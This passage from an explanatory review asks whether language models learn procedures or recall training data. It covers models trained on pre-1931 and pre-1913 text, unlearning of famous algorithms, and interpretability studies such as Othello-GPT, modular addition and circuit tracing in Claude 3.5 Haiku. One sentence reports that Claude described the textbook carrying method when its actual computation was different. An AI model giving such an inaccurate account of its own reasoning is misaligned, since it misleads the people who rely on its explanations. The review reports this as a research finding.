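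Neither study tested reasoning, and both used models that are tiny by current standards. Ruis and colleagues' models are also old by now, and their analysis left out post-training. Today's reasoning models learn much of their problem-solving during post-training, so an influence study of pretraining documents would miss a large part of what shaped their answers.

Even a perfect list of influential documents would not show how a model calculates. A model could learn a general procedure, a template or a set of rough heuristics from a document that explains the slope formula. The document could rank first in all three cases, because influence measures only what the model learned from.

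## Models trained on text whose contents are known

Tracing a finished model's answer to its sources is uncertain because researchers must search a huge corpus for the text that shaped it. To address contamination directly, they can also choose a model's training text and test the model on something they left out. A model trained only on text written by 1930 cannot have memorized a Python program, because Python was first released in 1991.

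To control what a model knows, some researchers train it on old text, while others write artificial text or try to delete knowledge from a finished model. Some also write text that contradicts itself to see which version a model adopts. Almost all these models are small or weak by current standards, so their successes are easier to interpret than their failures.

### A model that stops at 1930

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English from books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931. For comparison, they trained a "modern twin" on text from the web, using the same design and the same amount of computation.

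The twin scored higher on average in standard tests. Removing the questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap on tests of knowledge, and the two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from scanning errors in the older text. In a separate experiment, training on machine-read pages gave models only 30% of the benefit of training on human transcriptions of the same pages, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%. The twin was therefore trained on cleaner text as well as newer text, so it is an imperfect control.

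The most informative test used HumanEval, which consists of short Python programming problems. The prompt included a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples, and a problem counted as solved if at least one of 100 attempts worked. The models trained on old text did far worse than those trained on the web, which contains a lot of code, but improved slowly as they got larger. All their correct solutions were either one-line programs, such as one that adds two inputs, or small changes to an example in the prompt.

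In the best of these solutions, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message with a shift cipher, using a shift of 5. If the letters a to z have the numbers 0 to 25, the function calculates

new number = (old number + 5) mod 26,

where "mod 26" means the remainder after dividing by 26, so that the alphabet wraps round. The letter y is 24, which becomes 29 and then 3, or d. The model had to write the function that decodes the message. It copied the encoding function and changed the plus sign before the 5 to a minus sign. This is correct, since 3 - 5 is -2, which wraps round to 24 and gives y again.

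Levine and colleagues think this success suggests an understanding of inverse functions. The model had certainly not memorized the answer, and it changed the correct plus sign while keeping another in the same line that had to stay. But a model that tends to copy an example with one small edit could produce this solution by luck in 100 attempts. Books from before 1931 also explain ciphers and how subtraction undoes addition, so only the notation was new. The result is good evidence that a language model can apply an old idea in a new notation, but weak evidence that it can program.

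An independent developer later trained talkie on much more material, 100,000 records of a software agent fixing bugs, according to Hugging Face's *talkie-1930-coder* page. It then solved an average of 20 out of 446 real bug-fixing tasks, or 4.5%. The modern twin scored 5.75% after similar training, according to Featherless' *talkie-web-coder* page. The difference is not much larger than the variation between runs, so having read the web beforehand evidently gave the twin little advantage on these tasks. However, both scores are very low, and the new training text was full of modern code, so the experiment no longer tests what a model can do without having seen any.

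### Later knowledge that slipped in

When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed several laws he had signed. A model trained on no text after 1930 might have named Roosevelt, who was then governor of New York, but it could not have produced the names of laws from 1933. The answer also contained mistakes, including a wrong date for the Emergency Banking Act. The 13-billion-weight model also gave some correct details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

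Levine and colleagues tried to keep modern text out with a program that searched each document for word sequences typical of a later time. Modern text still gets through when a library's catalogue gives the wrong date, or when an old book has a new introduction or footnotes. More accurate text-recognition software doesn't solve the problem, because it uses modern AI models that sometimes insert modern facts into the pages they transcribe.

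These leaks affect some tests more than others. A stray introduction that mentions Roosevelt won't help a model write Python, so leaks are unlikely to explain the programming results. A test of whether the model can predict a discovery from the 1930s is much more vulnerable, because a single footnote could reveal the discovery.

Post-training can also introduce modern influences. Levine and colleagues built their first example conversations from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used a modern Claude model to grade talkie's replies. After this training, a smaller version of talkie wrote in the bulleted style of web articles.

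### A second model, ending in 1913

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) introduced TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion weights and stricter controls. Its corpus contains 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, mostly from books in Harvard's library. In post-training, the replies in the example conversations could use only words from a given historical passage, plus a short list of common function words. A program discarded any reply that broke this rule.

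Luo and colleagues tested for leaks with descriptions of 2,344 historical events up to 2025. They first measured how surprising each description was to a model, in bits per byte:

surprise = -log₂(probability of the description) / (length in bytes).

A 100-byte description to which the model gives a probability of 1 in 2^100 has a surprise of 1 bit per byte. For talkie and TypewriterLM, surprise began to rise around the year their training text ends. For Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, it stayed flat or fell slightly.

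They then asked the models to explain 1,744 of the events. After post-training, talkie correctly explained 53.3% of the events before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it. For TypewriterLM, the figures were 20.3% and 0.6%. These results suggest that leaks are rare, but TypewriterLM explained so few of the earlier events that its training text could also describe many later events it failed to explain.

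Two of its leaks concerned the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both to journals and other serials. The library's catalogue may date a serial by the year it began, so a volume from the 1960s can carry a date before 1913.

Luo and colleagues also found a way to separate a model's ability to make inferences from its familiarity with a style of language. They used HellaSwag, a test in which a model reads the start of an everyday scene and picks the most plausible of four continuations. They removed the questions about modern subjects and had Claude rewrite others in the prose of around 1800, so that baking cookies became baking biscuits at the hearth. The table shows accuracy before and after rewriting. Guessing would score 25%.

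| Model | Modern wording | Old wording |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| GPT-2 XL (2019) | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| talkie | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 36.2% | 40.0% |

When the questions were rewritten in old-fashioned wording, the modern models scored lower and TypewriterLM scored higher, so the rewriting cannot simply have made the questions harder or easier. Part of each model's score must depend on how familiar the wording is. But familiarity explains only part of Qwen3-4B's success, because even with the old-fashioned wording it scored more than twice what guessing would give.

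### Whether such models reach later discoveries

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model on text up to 1911 and seeing whether it discovers general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Attempts so far have mostly failed, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily* that draws on a report in *Nature*. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. He then described to it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and the lift thought experiment that helped Einstein towards general relativity.

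The model once answered that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. Most of its other answers sounded like plausible physics but showed no grasp of how the phenomena were connected. Even the good answer is hard to assess, because Newton had argued that light consists of particles, and nineteenth-century books discuss his theory at length. The model may have recombined old ideas, as physicists also do, but it wrote only one promising sentence and did not develop it into a theory.

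The same article describes a related experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and his colleagues. They gave a model the movements of simulated planets that obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something about the orbits, but it produced a different wrong law for each planetary system. Because the researchers had generated all the data themselves, they knew that one simple rule explained it and could see that the model had learned a collection of local rules instead.

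The failures of models trained on old text are weaker evidence about today's best models, because models trained on old text are much less capable. On HellaSwag and on school science questions, talkie does only slightly better than GPT-2 XL, which has about an eighth as many weights. Levine and colleagues planned to release a model at the level of GPT-3 in summer 2026, and estimated that over a trillion tokens of old text exist, enough to train one as capable as the original ChatGPT. They appear not to have released the GPT-3-level model. In September 2026, *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) still described the 13-billion-weight talkie as one of the largest models of its kind.

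### Removing an algorithm and asking for it back

Another way to test for rediscovery, which takes less computation, is to remove one piece of knowledge from a capable modern model. Zhao, Luo and colleagues did this with 20 famous computer science algorithms in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026). They used three open models: two versions of Qwen3 with 4 billion weights each and a Gemma 4 model with 12 billion.

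The unlearning method is a form of post-training in which the model answers questions about the algorithm it is meant to forget and a second model judges the answers. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it is readable and reveals nothing about the algorithm, and 0 otherwise. Afterwards the model gets a programming problem that the forgotten algorithm solves, with a time limit that slower methods would exceed. It can run its code, and if the code fails, a copy of the same model comments on what went wrong. Each model made 128 attempts per algorithm with no hint, with a general hint, and with step-by-step instructions.

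Without hints, 9 of the 20 algorithms were never recovered by any model. The table gives the Qwen3 reasoning model's success rates on five of the algorithms.

| Algorithm | Purpose | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadane | Find the run of numbers with the largest sum | 96.1% | 96.1% | 100% |
| Dijkstra | Find the shortest routes from one point in a network | 55.5% | 70.3% | 85.9% |
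| Knuth-Morris-Pratt | Find a word in a long text | 0% | 15.6% | 56.2% |
| Moore vote | Find the item that makes up most of a list | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Strassen | Multiply two grids of numbers | 0% | 0% | 25.0% |

The Qwen3 model carried out the Moore vote algorithm perfectly once it had the steps but never produced it unaided, which illustrates the difference between following a procedure and inventing one. The algorithm goes through a list once, keeping one candidate and a counter. When the counter is at zero, the next item becomes the candidate. The counter goes up by one if an item matches the candidate and down by one otherwise. An item that makes up more than half the list is always the final candidate.

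Whether this shows an inability to invent depends on how completely the knowledge was removed. If some of it remains, a success may be recall rather than reinvention. After unlearning, for example, the Qwen3 reasoning model still revealed something about Dijkstra's algorithm in 28% of test questions, so its success rate of 55.5% is weak evidence that it reinvented the method. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat the success rates as rough upper limits on what the models could invent. On this view, the nine failures are especially informative, because the models failed even though they may have retained some of the knowledge.

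That argument holds only if unlearning did no other damage. If it also harmed the model's general ability, or taught it to avoid anything resembling the algorithm, the success rate could be too low as well as too high. Zhao and colleagues reply that the models kept most of their ability on other tests and could program the algorithms when given detailed hints. The first point doesn't hold in every case. Gemma scored 82.2% on a mathematics competition before unlearning, but 53.3% after losing the Hungarian algorithm and 45.6% after losing a method for reversing a text-compression step. Both were among the nine algorithms it failed to recover. The second point shows that the models could still write the code, but not that they could still come up with the idea on their own. Only a model trained from scratch without the algorithm would provide a sure comparison, and the researchers say that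 would cost too much.

In another experiment, the researchers left the models' weights unchanged and only prevented the models from writing the algorithm's name. The share of problems solved fell by an average of 23 percentage points across four reasoning models, the largest with 31 billion weights. This suggests that writing a name such as "Dijkstra" helps a model retrieve the rest of the method. Still, without the name, the models solved problems for 92.5% of the algorithms at least once, compared with 98.8% with it, so for most algorithms they had some other way to reach the solution.

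The Qwen3 reasoning model also wrote less after each failure and sometimes gave up. Comments on its mistakes raised its average success rate from 20.5% to 30.1%, but it recovered the same number of algorithms. More persistence helped it complete methods it could already find but didn't lead it to new ones. All the models in the main experiment were small, and Zhao and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings apply to larger ones.

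### Small models trained on strings of letters

Artificial text gives researchers even more control, because they know every example a model was trained on. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues at Arizona State University used a system called DataAlchemy to train small networks from scratch on strings of letters and two operations. One operation replaces each letter with the letter 13 places further along the alphabet, and the other rotates the string by a fixed number of positions. The model applies two operations in a row and writes the intermediate string as its chain of thought. For example, BIRD becomes OVEQ and then QOVE.

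A model was 100% accurate on combinations of operations that appeared in its training text. When researchers trained a model on three of the four possible ordered pairs of operations and tested it on the fourth, accuracy fell to 0.01%, although the training text included both operations in both positions. Models trained on strings of four letters failed on strings of two, three, five or six, and models trained on two operations failed on one or three. Accuracy also fell when the researchers inserted, deleted or changed tokens in the prompt, especially tokens that named the letters or the operations.

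Some models also reached a correct answer through the wrong steps. The result is the same whether the letters change first or move first. If they move first, BIRD becomes DBIR but still ends as QOVE. A model trained on one order could therefore write those steps when the prompt asked for the other order, and still end with the right string.

The DataAlchemy team concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning reproduces patterns from the training data and breaks down outside them. The evidence is very strong for these models, because the researchers knew exactly what was missing from the training data. But a network trained on only three combinations of two operations can do as well by learning each pair as a single command as by learning the operations separately, and it then can't interpret a fourth pair. A large model is trained on millions of instructions in different combinations, so learning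 every combination separately would be a much worse strategy. The researchers also found that a tiny share of examples of the missing kind was enough to restore accuracy on it.

Results from larger models support only part of the conclusion. Small changes of format defeated the smaller models, but stronger models cope with most rewording, and GPT-4 learned to add in base 8 from one worked example in the prompt. Some older large models also fail on new combinations, as GPT-4 did with unusual cipher shifts, but this is hard to reconcile with GPT-6 Astra's scores on games it had never seen. The limit on length has lasted longest. Large models still become unreliable on long tasks, though in the best case this happens after many hundreds of steps rather than at one letter more than they practised.

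### How prediction can produce a procedure

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, propose that whether a model learns a procedure or memorizes cases depends on how far back in the training text it must look to choose the next token. When the last few tokens are enough, the same short contexts recur in many different problems, and the model can learn what follows each one. If the choice depends on a long stretch of text, nearly every context is new, and the model can only compare it with roughly similar ones.

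For example, to solve -4(2x + 13) + 10 = -122, we subtract 10 to get -4(2x + 13) = -132, divide by -4 to get 2x + 13 = 33, subtract 13 to get 2x = 20, and find that x = 10. Once we reach 2x + 13 = 33, we don't need the earlier lines to finish. Countless other equations lead to the same line, so a model that has learned how to continue from it can do so in all of them.

Nadgir and colleagues describe such text as a map in which every point is a short context and every arrow adds one token. A worked solution is a route through the map. Their first theorem says that if training examples are random routes, then the number of examples needed to cover all but a fraction ε of the routes is, on average, at most

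(number of arrows) / ε,

where a route counts as covered if each of its arrows has appeared in some example. Suppose that a problem has 30 stages, that there are two possible situations at each, and that either can lead to either at the next stage. There are four arrows between each stage and the next, which makes 116 in all, but 2^30 routes, or more than a billion. By the theorem, 116 / 0.05, or 2,320 examples, are enough on average to cover 95% of them. A model that has learned the arrows can then solve hundreds of millions of problems it has never seen.

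They also prove that for certain maps of this kind, short routes are enough to include every arrow, so a model could learn from short problems and solve much longer ones. Small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) behaved much as the theory predicts. The number of examples they needed grew in proportion to the number of arrows, and some learned over 95% of the routes from as little as one hundred-billionth of them. But when the researchers disguised the tokens with a code that changed along the route, the networks needed many more examples. The short contexts no longer recurred in the text, and the networks did not learn the simpler pattern underneath.

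Nadgir and colleagues trained the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B to solve equations. When the training solutions gave the new equation after every operation, the model got 97.3% of answers right. When the solutions listed only the operations, such as "subtract 10 from both sides", it got 58.7%, hardly better than the 56.4% of a model that answered immediately. In a second task, models had to track where people in a story believed objects were. Models that wrote out the current situation after each event got 86.6% right, while those that retold the events at similar length got 43.8%. The benefit therefore came from recording intermediate results, not simply from writing more.

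When its reasoning was left unaltered, the model that wrote every equation never reached a right answer through wrong steps. The model that listed only operations did so in 16.6% of its correct answers. When Nadgir and colleagues inserted random operations into the reasoning, the equation-writing model lost more accuracy because it tended to carry errors forward. The other model more often gave the right answer, even when its written steps did not lead there. They found that skipping the inserted operations did not explain its accuracy. This ability to answer correctly despite wrong steps may be why altering a chain of thought sometimes has little effect on the answer, as in the experiments with removed steps.

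The step-by-step equation solver was reliable on problems of up to 12 operations, the longest in its training data, and less accurate on longer ones. The theorems show that short examples can contain every step a longer problem needs, but they don't guarantee that a real network will apply those steps without errors.

Nadgir and colleagues also checked whether larger models rely on recent text in ordinary problems. They let Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B see only the question and the most recent part of their own reasoning. With about a tenth of the usual reasoning visible, both models kept roughly 90% of their accuracy on GSM8K and 80% on a harder set of mathematics problems. On graduate-level science questions, the smaller model kept 65% and the larger one 80%. When the smaller model saw the same amount of its reasoning from random places instead, it kept only 0% to 27% of its normal accuracy.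 The models therefore needed the recent text in particular, but the test doesn't show what the network computes from that text, or that the models originally learned to reason in the way the theory describes.

The model only joins steps it has already seen, so a sceptic could accept all of this and still call it recombination. But a general procedure can also consist of remembered steps, if they cover every case that can arise. The theory also accounts for the DataAlchemy results, because the fourth pair of operations required a step from a context that never appeared in training. It does not explain how a model could find a step that nobody had written down, as reinventing the Moore vote algorithm would have required.

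## What the computation inside the network looks like

Even when researchers know all of a model's training text, its answers may not show whether it learned a procedure or a collection of special cases. Researchers can also look inside the network and inspect every number in its calculation, but there are billions of these numbers and none is labeled.

### Reading and changing the network's activity

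A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers and revises the list in a series of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a block of simple units called neurons processes the result. Both add their output to the list:

new list = old list + attention output + neuron output.

After the last layer, the network turns the list at the current position into a score for every possible next token, then turns the scores into probabilities.

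A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some quantity from a network's activity. Jin and Rinard used one to identify the states a program passes through. If a probe works on new cases, the network's activity contains information about the quantity. But a powerful probe might compute the quantity from cruder information, and a network may contain information it never uses.

Researchers therefore also change the activity and check whether the output changes to match. Suppose a probe reads 9 while a model is solving (4 + 5) * 3. If researchers change the activity so that the probe reads 8, and the answer changes from 27 to 24, the model was using that number as an intermediate result. They can also switch off part of the network, or copy in activity from a different prompt, which is called patching.

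### A game board reconstructed from moves

The best-known experiment of this kind uses Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A legal move traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves does not directly show who holds which square.

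Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only the names of the squares, such as F4 and D6, without a board, colours or rules. In new games, its preferred move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorization can't explain this, because the error rate was only 0.02% when the researchers left every game that opened with C5, about a quarter of the possible games, out of the training data.

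They then trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the network's internal values, got at least 20% of the squares wrong, while a more flexible probe got 1.7% wrong. The same type of flexible probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained network, so its accuracy on the trained network could not be explained simply by reconstructing the board from traces of the moves. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later described a linear representation of the board in the same network.

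To see whether Othello-GPT uses this representation, Li and colleagues altered it. If E6 held a white disc, for example, they adjusted the network's activity in small steps until the probe classified the disc as black, and did the same in each later layer. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed. Over 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if its predictions had not changed.

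The intervention worked equally well on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, where it reduced the average number of errors from 2.59 to 0.06. No training game contained these positions, so the network could not have copied its moves from one. This is strong evidence that a network trained only to predict sequences can build and use a representation of what the sequences describe.

The result doesn't depend on one network design. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello games and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. Still, a game with a few exact rules is much easier to represent than most of what people write about.

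### Addition on a circle

Researchers have worked out almost the whole algorithm that one very small network uses. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

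The network adds numbers by arranging them around a circle, like the hours on a clock. In a smaller example that divides by 7 instead of 113, the numbers run from 0 to 6, and each step around the circle is 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees. The number 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7 degrees. These angles add up to 462.9 degrees, which is a full turn plus 102.9 degrees, or two steps. The answer is therefore 2, which is also the remainder when 9 is divided by 7.

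The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines two angles x and y with the rules

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y - sin x sin y,

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.

For 5 and 4, the cosine is (-0.22)(-0.90) - (-0.97)(-0.43), or -0.22, and the sine comes to 0.97. These are the cosine and sine of 102.9 degrees. The network then scores each possible answer c by

cos(x + y - angle of c),

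which is 1 for the correct answer and lower for the others. The neighbouring answers 1 and 3 still score 0.62, so a single circle leaves only a narrow lead. The network therefore adds up the scores from several circles with steps of different sizes. The table shows the effect for 5 + 4.

| Possible answer | One circle | Adding a circle with double steps | Adding another with triple steps |
|---|---|---|---|
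| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | 0.40 | -0.50 |
| 0 or 4 | -0.22 | -1.12 | -0.50 |
| 5 or 6 | -0.90 | -0.28 | -0.50 |

The real network used five circles. Accuracy fell to the level of guessing when Nanda and colleagues removed these circles from its calculation, and performance improved slightly when they removed all the other wave patterns instead. This makes it very unlikely that the network computed its answers in some other way that the circles merely happened to describe.

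The network soon memorized every training example, but it did badly on new pairs until it had gone through the training set about 10,000 times. Its accuracy on new pairs then rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a delayed jump grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that the circular algorithm had developed gradually while the network still contained the memorized answers. The jump came when a training penalty on large weights removed those answers.

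Other networks solve the same problem differently. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) reports that Zhong and colleagues found an alternative algorithm they named "pizza", and networks that ran several algorithms in parallel. All these networks went through thousands of repetitions of one exact task, so they show what training can produce but not what a model trained on ordinary text will usually learn.

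### Tracing Claude's intermediate steps

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, they built a substitute for the model's neuron blocks out of 30 million features, which are patterns of activity that a person can often name, such as "Texas" or "rhymes with it". They traced which features strengthened which others in the substitute, then checked the result by changing activity in the original model.

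In one test, Claude had to complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". It might have remembered a similar sentence, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. The tracing showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. A remembered link between Dallas and Austin cannot explain this change, but such a link did exist and raised the probability of "Austin" alongside the two-step route.

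Claude also selected some words several words before it wrote them. It continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, they inserted features for either "rabbit" or "green", and the next line ended with the inserted word 70% of the time. A model trained to predict one token at a time can therefore prepare for a later one. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, either because Claude doesn't always plan or because their method missed some plans.

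To add 36 and 59, Claude used two calculations in parallel. One gave a rough sum near 92. The other used a remembered fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the textbook method of carrying the 1, which did not match the calculation it had used.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in texts where no sum was written out. In a table of astronomical measurements, it helped Claude predict that a period starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45, since the previous periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. In a list of references, Claude had to give the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998.

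This reuse is better evidence of generalization than the correct answer to 36 + 59, because a template for written sums would not apply to a list of references. Claude also used many of the same features to find the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms from an English prompt, Claude gave a synonym in each language. The operation was therefore partly independent of the words that expressed it.

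Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are successes. The examples show that Claude sometimes works in these ways, but not how often.

### Arithmetic from many rough rules

Claude's method of addition resembles a less impressive one found in older models. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion weights, along with Pythia and GPT-J, on short problems such as 226 - 68 that they had to answer immediately. In the smaller Llama model, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers (1.5% of the layer's neurons) were enough to produce most of the correct answers.

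Most of these neurons follow a simple rule. One becomes active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond, for example, when the first number is even or when a number falls within a certain range. Each rule that fits 226 - 68 slightly raises the score of 158, and together these increases give it the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They assigned 91% of the important neurons to such rules.

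The researchers tested the explanation by switching neurons off. Switching off all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and had less effect on other problems. Switching off neurons for several of the rules that applied to a particular problem lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number for other rules. In Pythia, switching off 25 of the relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

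The rules also help explain the models' mistakes. On problems the smaller Llama model got wrong, slightly more rules applied, on average, than on problems it got right, but together they raised the correct answer's score by less. Nikankin and colleagues followed Pythia through training and found that the rules developed gradually. They found no sign that another method had produced its correct answers earlier in training.

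Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorized answers. The evidence supports this well for immediate answers to short problems, but the conclusion may not extend much further. Llama 3 handles each number up to 1,000 as a single token, which makes it harder to work digit by digit, and the researchers acknowledge that models with a token for each digit might use a different method. They also defined the types of rule themselves, so they may have missed a larger pattern that connects the rules.

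### Good predictions without a consistent map or law

Othello-GPT predicted legal moves by tracking the board, but a model can predict well without any consistent representation of its subject. For example, a model could be trained on lists of turns that taxis have taken through a city. At most corners of a street grid, a driver can go left, right or straight ahead, so a model that treated every turn as legal would be right nearly all the time without having any map.

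*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) proposes a stricter test. It treats the world as a finite automaton with one state for each street corner or board position, and proves that a model has fully recovered the automaton if and only if it allows exactly the right next tokens after every valid sequence. A model that is right most of the time may still be far from recovering it, because two corners may allow the same next two turns and differ only four blocks later, where one route reaches a river.

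The test therefore compares longer continuations. To pass, a model must allow the same set of continuations after two routes that end at the same corner, and a different set after routes that end at different corners. Keyon Vafa and his colleagues, who devised the test, found models that predicted routes well but had no consistent map of the streets.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) explains how Sendhil Mullainathan and his colleagues tested the model of simulated planets that produced wrong laws of gravity. The model predicted orbits accurately. To find out whether it relied on Newton's law, they trained it further on a small number of examples in which the correct output was the force on a planet. Many rules fit a few examples, so the way a model extends them to new cases reveals what it has learned to expect. Newton's law gives the force as

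F = G m₁ m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The wrong laws are the formulas that the researchers found when they looked for one that matched the model's answers.

The result is good evidence that a model can predict accurately without learning the underlying law, but weaker evidence that this model had learned nothing general about orbits. Astronomers predicted planetary positions with Kepler's ellipses for decades before Newton explained them, and the model could also have learned a useful description of the path that doesn't involve forces. That description would be of little help when the task changed from predicting positions to predicting forces.

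### How one network can contain both

These findings are compatible because a network can combine several methods to produce one answer. Every attention head and neuron adds its output to the same list of numbers. Adding 1 to a token's score multiplies its odds by about 2.7. Suppose the direct link from Dallas puts the score for "Austin" 2 points above that of another city, and the route through Texas adds 3 more. The first alone would make "Austin" about 7 times as likely as the other city and the second alone about 20 times, but together they make it about 148 times as likely. Training favors anything that makes the right token more probable, so learning the longer route creates no pressure to remove the shortcut.

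Lindsey and colleagues found several mechanisms at work in almost every prompt they examined. The network for modular addition also had more than one mechanism until the penalty on large weights removed its memorized answers. A large language model has far more to learn in fewer passes through its training text, so training may never fully remove its memorized answers.

A network can also be structured at one level and a patchwork of rules at another. Nikankin and colleagues cite later work that found Othello-GPT itself relies on many separate heuristics. The earlier result still holds, because changing the represented board changes the predicted moves in the right way. The network can represent the board accurately and still work out the colour of each square from many rules that each cover only certain positions.

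Claude's addition shows that the difference between heuristics and a general procedure can be small. If the rough estimate is always less than 5 away from the true sum and the last digit is right, combining them gives the exact answer. For example, if the true sum is 95, an estimate of 92 and a last digit of 5 give 95. But if the estimate is 89, the nearest number ending in 5 is 85, which is off by ten. So the two parts work as a general procedure only where the estimate is reliable.

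Most of these studies also examine answers that a model gives immediately. A reasoning model can write out the problem in columns, so that each step only requires adding or subtracting single digits. It could use remembered facts or rough rules for each step and still follow a correct procedure overall. Evidence of heuristics in an immediate answer therefore doesn't show that the model also relies on them when it writes out its work.

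### Whether reasoning and recall have separate directions

If a network contains both methods, something may determine which one dominates. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for such a switch in four families of models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They recorded the activity at the end of questions that mainly require reasoning, such as (5 + 2) * 3, and of questions that mainly require recall, such as the capital of the USA. They then calculated

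direction = average activity on reasoning questions - average activity on recall questions.

Activity along this direction separated the two kinds of question well in both English and Chinese. In Llama 3 8B, it had a correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4o's ratings of how much reasoning each question required. Programming problems, which require both reasoning and recall, fell near the boundary.

Hong and colleagues then moved the activity along this direction while the models were answering, towards reasoning for reasoning questions and towards recall for recall questions. Accuracy rose in most cases, but the size of the gain varied widely.

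| Model and test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, exam questions needing reasoning | 29.2% | 44.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, exam questions needing reasoning | 24.2% | 33.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, school word problems (GSM8K) | 49.0% | 53.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, factual questions (PopQA) | 33.4% | 35.6% |
| Mistral 7B, word problems in several languages | 12.0% | 12.0% |

Pushing the models towards recall lowered their accuracy more on GSM-Symbolic, the version of GSM8K with changed numbers, than on GSM8K itself. Hong and colleagues suggest that the models had seen GSM8K during training and could answer some of its questions from memory. That could explain the difference, but GSM-Symbolic also contains larger numbers, and any disturbance might lower accuracy more on harder arithmetic.

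The direction clearly affects performance, but it may represent the subject of a question, or how the answer should begin, rather than a switch between two methods. Either might help a model answer. The researchers chose which way to push for each type of question and tuned the strength of the push on similar questions, so the gains don't show that a model can make this choice for itself.

Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, gives good reason for this doubt. In Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, a single direction separated 200 mathematics questions from 200 factual ones of similar length with 99.75% accuracy. But a simple classifier using only the words in the questions reached 96%, so the direction may largely reflect differences in vocabulary.

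Nabi also compared the model with a version trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. A single direction still separated the questions almost perfectly, but the direction had changed. The average cosine between the old and new directions across the layers was 0.453, an angle of about 63 degrees, where 1 would mean no change. A direction found before this training may therefore not mark the same distinction afterwards. Nabi did not test whether changing the activity affected the answers, so the study can't show whether the model's way of reasoning had changed too.

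### What reinforcement learning changes inside a model

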